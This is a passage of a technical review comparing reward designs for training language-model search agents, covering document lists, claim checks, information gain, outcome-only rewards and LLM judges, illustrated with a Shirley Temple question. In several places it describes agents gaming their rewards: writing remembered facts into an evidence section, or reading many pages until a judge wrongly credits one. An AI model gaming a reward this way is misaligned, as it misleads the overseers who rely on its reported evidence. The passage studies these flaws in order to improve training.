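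Average accuracy on five test sets was 32.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.3% with the outcome reward alone, and 34.3% for the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.6%. Almost half of the smaller model's gain came from one test set, GAIA. These gains show that crediting individual searches can help on the live web, but Luo and colleagues did not train a version that matched listed documents, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from accepting any page that states the fact.

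Like a document list, a claim list can cover only one route to the answer. In one published example, the answer is the academic journal that printed an article about African literature with "polyphony" in its title. The seven claims include the year a concert tour ended and the year the film *Lincoln* came out. An agent that searches for the article directly could find the journal but find evidence for only three of the seven claims.

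Such shortcuts may be common. Luo and colleagues examined eight attempts at each of 320 training questions. The agent found support for only 42% of the claims in the median correct attempt, compared with 26% in the median incorrect one. In some of the correct attempts, the agent probably took a shorter route. In others, it may have relied on memory or found evidence that the judge missed. Weighting claims heavily would penalise all three. When the team raised the weight of the search advantage from 0.5 to 1, the smaller model's accuracy on GAIA fell from 45.9% to 37.2%.

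A simpler check looks only for names. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, trained a model that rewrites another agent's search queries. For each search step, their data lists the entities that the agent should find, such as a person or an organisation. The program runs both the original and the rewritten queries on a live search engine and calculates

reward = (recovered + 0.1 × kept − 0.8 × lost − 0.2 × missed) / all expected entities

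A query finds an entity when at least three of its ten result snippets contain the entity's name. An entity counts as recovered if only the rewritten queries find it, lost if only the original queries do, kept if both sets do, and missed if neither does.

This rule works the same way whoever published a page, but it makes credit easier to earn for facts that many pages repeat. Suppose the expected entity is "Chief of Protocol". A query aimed at State Department records might return O2 and nine pages that don't mention the post, which is too few matches to earn credit. A general query that returns three copies of the Wikipedia article would earn it. Like answer match, the rule also wrongly counts snippets that contain the name in an unrelated context.

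Chen and colleagues first trained the rewriting model to imitate GPT-5.2 and then trained it further with this reward. Averaged over four test sets, the second stage raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with one search agent and 1.4 points with another. The agents stayed the same and only their queries changed, so the gains show that the reward improves queries. Its effect on an agent's own choice of sources remains untested.

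### Scoring evidence by its effect on the answer

Some rewards use the reference answer, rather than a list of documents or claims, to measure how much the retrieved text helps a model answer correctly, so O2 can earn as much as W2. However, it is difficult to separate the effect of the text from what the model already knew.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, separate searching from answering. The agent in training collects documents, and another model, which training does not change, answers from them. The reward is the improvement over one plain search:

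reward = accuracy with the agent's documents − accuracy with the top three documents for the original question

If the answering model reaches "Chief of Protocol" from either W1 and W2 or W1 and O2, both attempts get the same reward. The team trained only on questions that the answering model got wrong after the plain search, so the second term is always zero. This filter removes many, but not all, of the questions that the model can answer from memory. The model might fail to identify the actress after the plain search, then identify Temple from W1 and answer from memory of her later career. The agent would get full credit without finding any evidence of the protocol post.

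Jiang and colleagues trained a search agent on 2,400 examples and compared the documents it found with those found by a Search-R1 agent trained on 170,000. Average accuracy on six test sets was higher with their agent's documents for all three answering models (56.1% against 54.0%, 57.6% against 56.4%, and 58.9% against 57.8%). On MuSiQue, however, their agent was 3 to 4 points behind. All of these tests used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Memory clearly matters on these questions, since one of the answering models, Claude 3 Haiku, got 38.9% of them right with no documents.

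*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the agent write out the evidence it found before it answers. A small model from a different family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then answers the question from that evidence, and the agent earns points for the word overlap between this second answer and the reference answer. Using a different family makes the two models less likely to share biases. However, both models could have memorized a fact as well known as Temple's career.

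The agent can also write a remembered fact into its evidence. The instructions require it to keep the original wording of the search results, but the format reward checks only that the evidence section is present and properly marked. If the agent writes "Temple served as Chief of Protocol" from memory, the second model can repeat the claim, and the agent can still get full credit. Comparing the evidence with the search results would prevent this without a gold list.

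A small answering model may introduce its own source preference. If it handles flowing prose better than bare records such as O2, evidence from W2 will receive a higher reward, although both pages contain the fact. Zhao and colleagues report improvements of up to 32.2% over other retrieval systems, but that comparison tests their whole method, not the evidence reward alone.

Information gain is a finer measure of the same kind of help. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, calculate it from the probability that the model gives to the reference answer before and after it reads a search result:

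information gain = log P(answer | earlier text and new result) − log P(answer | earlier text)

If O2 raises the probability of "Chief of Protocol" from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the model already gave the answer a probability of 0.9 and O2 raises it to 0.95, the gain is only about 0.05. Crediting evidence by this gain largely avoids rewarding evidence that gives the model no new information.

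But the information gain from an intermediate page can depend on whether the model can supply the rest of the chain from memory. W1 identifies Temple as the actress but does not mention the protocol post. If the model's memory includes her career, W1 makes the right answer much more likely and gets a large gain. Otherwise, W1 gets almost none, even though it is just as necessary.

Zhong and colleagues use information gain to steer exploration during training. After a result with a high gain, the program starts an extra attempt from that point, and after a low one it prompts the agent to look for what is missing. IGPO, described earlier, uses this kind of gain as a reward, but Zhong and colleagues do not. Their reward adds 0.2 if the agent's summary of the evidence contains the reference answer.

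Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, address the memory problem directly. They estimate two quantities:

- Necessity is 1 minus the estimated probability that the model can answer correctly without searching.
- Reliance is the estimated probability that the answer would change if the program deleted the search results from the model's context just before it answers.

Running these tests for every attempt would be expensive. The team runs them on a separate set of questions and trains small predictors to estimate the outcomes from the model's internal activations. They repeat this from time to time, because the model changes during training. Correct answers then earn

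after searching: 1 + λ × reliance × necessity − η (if the agent searched more than once)

without searching: 1 + α × estimated probability of answering correctly without searching

Suppose λ and α are both 0.4 and η is 0.1, which are invented values. If the model has a 10% chance of knowing the answer, necessity is 0.9. An O2 attempt with two searches and a reliance of 0.8 earns about 1.19. An attempt that finds the same pages but answers mostly from memory, with a reliance of 0.1, earns about 0.94. A lucky answer without any search earns 1.04. W2 would earn the same as O2 at the same reliance.

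This is the most careful treatment of memory among these rewards, but an agent can also show high reliance on unsound evidence, such as a page that contains the right answer but no real support for it. The test can also understate reliance, because it leaves the agent's earlier reasoning in place. If the agent has already written that O2 names her as Chief of Protocol, deleting O2 may not change the answer, and a well-supported attempt would look like one that relied on memory. The penalty for repeated searches also discourages the agent from checking W2 against O2.

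Cheng and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of other methods, with fewer searches in their main comparisons. To test whether their agent used its evidence, they replaced a fact in the retrieved text and counted how often the agent kept its original answer. Their agent relied on the retrieved text more than the other search agents in the comparison did. The experiments used the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, so they don't test whether an agent trained with this method still uses other websites.

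### Rewarding only the answer

Dropping the retrieval reward removes its false negatives. The W2, O2 and play attempts all earn 1, as does an attempt that goes through the film's sequel. The developer needs only an answer key, though the key can also be incomplete or out of date. Accepting several answers, as Zhang, Niu and colleagues did in *A²Search*, reduces the problem of incomplete keys.

In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show that such a simple reward can work on the web. They generated difficult questions from Wikipedia and had a 14-billion-parameter model imitate successful attempts by OpenAI's o3. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This second stage raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 4.7% to 15.3%.

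To reduce the number of groups in which every attempt fails, they also kept only questions that the model answered correctly in 25% to 75% of trial attempts. At a true success rate of 25%, the chance that eight attempts all get the same score is about 10%, and at 50% it is less than 1%. Most groups would therefore produce an update even without a bonus for documents, at least early in training. However, the agent gets no practice on questions it can't yet answer.

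In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained one version with a Wikipedia search tool and another with their own web search tool, then tested both with the web tool. The version trained with the web tool scored 10.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 6.7% for the other, and was 4.4 and 2.3 points ahead on two Chinese test sets. The web tool also produced better page summaries, so access to more websites may explain only part of the difference.

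Developers who use only the outcome reward may lose some accuracy, although the evidence from Huang and colleagues and from *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* is mixed. Outcome rewards also credit lucky guesses, and they don't prevent the narrowing that can happen even with perfect labels.

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise in which the final answer alone determines each attempt's average advantage, but correct attempts divide it unevenly among their searches. A language model marks the searches that found new, relevant evidence and were based on sound reasoning, and training moves the credit to them. If a correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and only one of its three searches qualifies, that search gets +3 and the other two get 0. In failed attempts, all searches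 are penalized equally.

Under this design, if all the attempts at the Temple question are correct, their advantages are zero and there is nothing to redistribute. The W2 and O2 attempts therefore tie, whereas a coverage bonus would score them differently. If other attempts fail and the judge overlooks O2, the query that found O2 gets no credit and W1's query gets all of it. But the judge's mistake never gives a query in a correct attempt a negative advantage.

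On 400 difficult questions, the method raised average accuracy slightly, from 29.9% to 31.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 21.0% to 22.3% for a smaller one. The searches again used the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In a check of 97 search rounds, the judge agreed with human annotators 95% of the time.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows how often a list is wrong can adjust the reward instead of the list. If a recognised page earns 1 and any other page earns 0, the standard adjustment uses J, the measure of reward accuracy from the earlier error model:

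corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

If the false positive rate is 5% and J is 0.45, as before, a credited page receives a reward of (1 − 0.05) / 0.45, or about 2.11, and any other page receives about −0.11. The average reward is then 1 for valid pages and 0 for invalid pages, as it would be with a perfect list.

The correction does not fix the rewards for individual pages. O2 still earns less than W2 on the Temple question, and a larger reward for some other listed page offsets the shortfall in the average. With standard GRPO, the correction often has no effect, because it subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's calculation cancels both when the attempts differ only in their retrieval reward. In the earlier group of four correct answers, the advantages would stay at +0.87 and −0.87.

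More seriously, the formula assumes one error rate for all valid pages. In the earlier invented example, the list includes 90% of Wikipedia's valid pages and 20% of the official site's, and J is 0.52. Dividing by 0.52 gives valid pages an average of 1.73 on Wikipedia and 0.38 on the official site, when both averages should be 1.

In that example, the correction makes the bias worse. Wikipedia's lead in average retrieval reward grows from 0.53 to 1.02, while the official site's lead on answers stays at 0.15. The retrieval weight at which the less reliable source wins therefore falls from 0.28 to about 0.15. A developer using a weight of 0.25 would go from just below the threshold to well above it.

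Using a separate rate for each source would correct the averages. A listed Wikipedia page would earn 1 / 0.90, or 1.11, and a listed official page would earn 1 / 0.20, or 5. The average retrieval reward would then be 0.80 for Wikipedia and 0.95 for the official site, matching how often each source is valid. To estimate the rates, the developer would need to audit a sample of pages from every source. If the list comes entirely from Wikipedia, the official site's rate is zero, and no multiplier can correct for pages that never earn credit.

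Even correct averages may not be enough with standard GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation, which can remove most of the effect of the size of a gap in score. In the earlier calculation, separate corrections would let the official site also win when both pages are on the list. This would raise its share of questions from about 21% to 34%, but Wikipedia would still win on 59%. The correction therefore also requires a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. No study of search agents seems to have measured the effect of either kind of correction.

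### The five remedies on the Temple question

The table's first three columns show what each page would contribute to the reward. The last column covers an attempt that reads only W1 and answers correctly from memory.

| Remedy | W1 | W2 | O2 | W1 only, then a correct answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list | Credit | Credit | Credit if a search found it and the judge accepted it | Credit for the answer and W1 |
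| Claims | Credit | Credit | Credit if the judge recognises the fact | Credit for the answer and the first claim |
| Effect on the answer | Little, unless the model remembers her career | Credit | Credit | Often full credit |
| Answer alone | No separate credit | No separate credit | No separate credit | Full credit |
| One error rate for all sources | Larger credit | Larger credit | None | Credit for the answer, larger credit for W1 |

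Claim checking is the only remedy here that directly rewards both W1 and O2 without anyone having to find O2 beforehand. It also distinguishes a sourced answer from a remembered one. If developers can't trust their judge, the outcome reward is safer, because it can't favour W2 over O2 when both lead to the right answer.

### What a judge's mistakes cost

A language-model judge can mistakenly credit any useless page it reads, which seldom happens when credit depends on a list of documents. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of pages that don't support a claim, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that reads ten such pages then has a 40% chance of getting credit for the claim, and one that reads 40 has an 87% chance. An agent could therefore learn to collect pages until the judge makes a mistake.

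In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the agent continued to search more than the one trained on outcomes alone. Its accuracy also improved, so much of the extra searching was probably useful, but a count of searches can't rule out that it wasn't.

A judge that credits unlisted pages should probably be strict, because accepting weak pages may do more harm than missing good ones. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false positives did more damage than false negatives. MemRetriever's agent also learned from its early reward to keep items that only looked relevant.

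Yet a strict judge could bring back the original bias. Luo and colleagues tell their judge to count only passages that explicitly contain the fact. O2 lists the appointment of Shirley Jane Temple Black but doesn't mention her films, so the judge might not count it as evidence about the actress. W2 states the connection explicitly. If official records often use formal names and leave out background, a strict judge would reject them more often than encyclopedia articles. Li and colleagues also accept passages from which a reader can clearly infer the fact, which would help O2 but makes it easier for the judge to accept weak pages.

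A judge may also prefer some sources over others, as the models that Song and colleagues tested did. Hiding the web address would remove one cause of this preference, although a page's wording can still reveal where it came from. But if the judge then checked only whether a page states a fact, it would give a careless content farm as much credit as the State Department.

Published checks of these judges are too small to settle such questions. Luo and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 67 claims from ten attempts. Its accuracy in deciding whether the evidence supported the claim was 91%, or about six errors. If the claims were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. The overall figure also doesn't separate wrongly accepted evidence from wrongly rejected evidence, or errors on Wikipedia from errors on other sites. A developer would need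 those separate rates to know whether the judge had replaced one source preference with another.

### Tests on the open web

Three of these studies trained agents with web search, so the agents could find pages like O2. Luo and colleagues checked claims, Chen and colleagues counted names, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the answer. The experiments with *s3*, *R-Search*, *Search-G1* and the redistributed outcome reward used Wikipedia for the general questions described here.

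None of these studies seems to have measured whether its agent read a wider range of websites after training. Chen and colleagues came closest, finding that the average overlap between queries in the same batch fell from 0.41 to 0.29 when an agent used their system. More varied queries may lead to more varied sources, but different queries about Shirley Temple can all return the same Wikipedia article. A developer could also balance the training data so that each source has the better evidence equally often. Song and colleagues did this with shopping items, but nobody seems to have tried it with a search agent.
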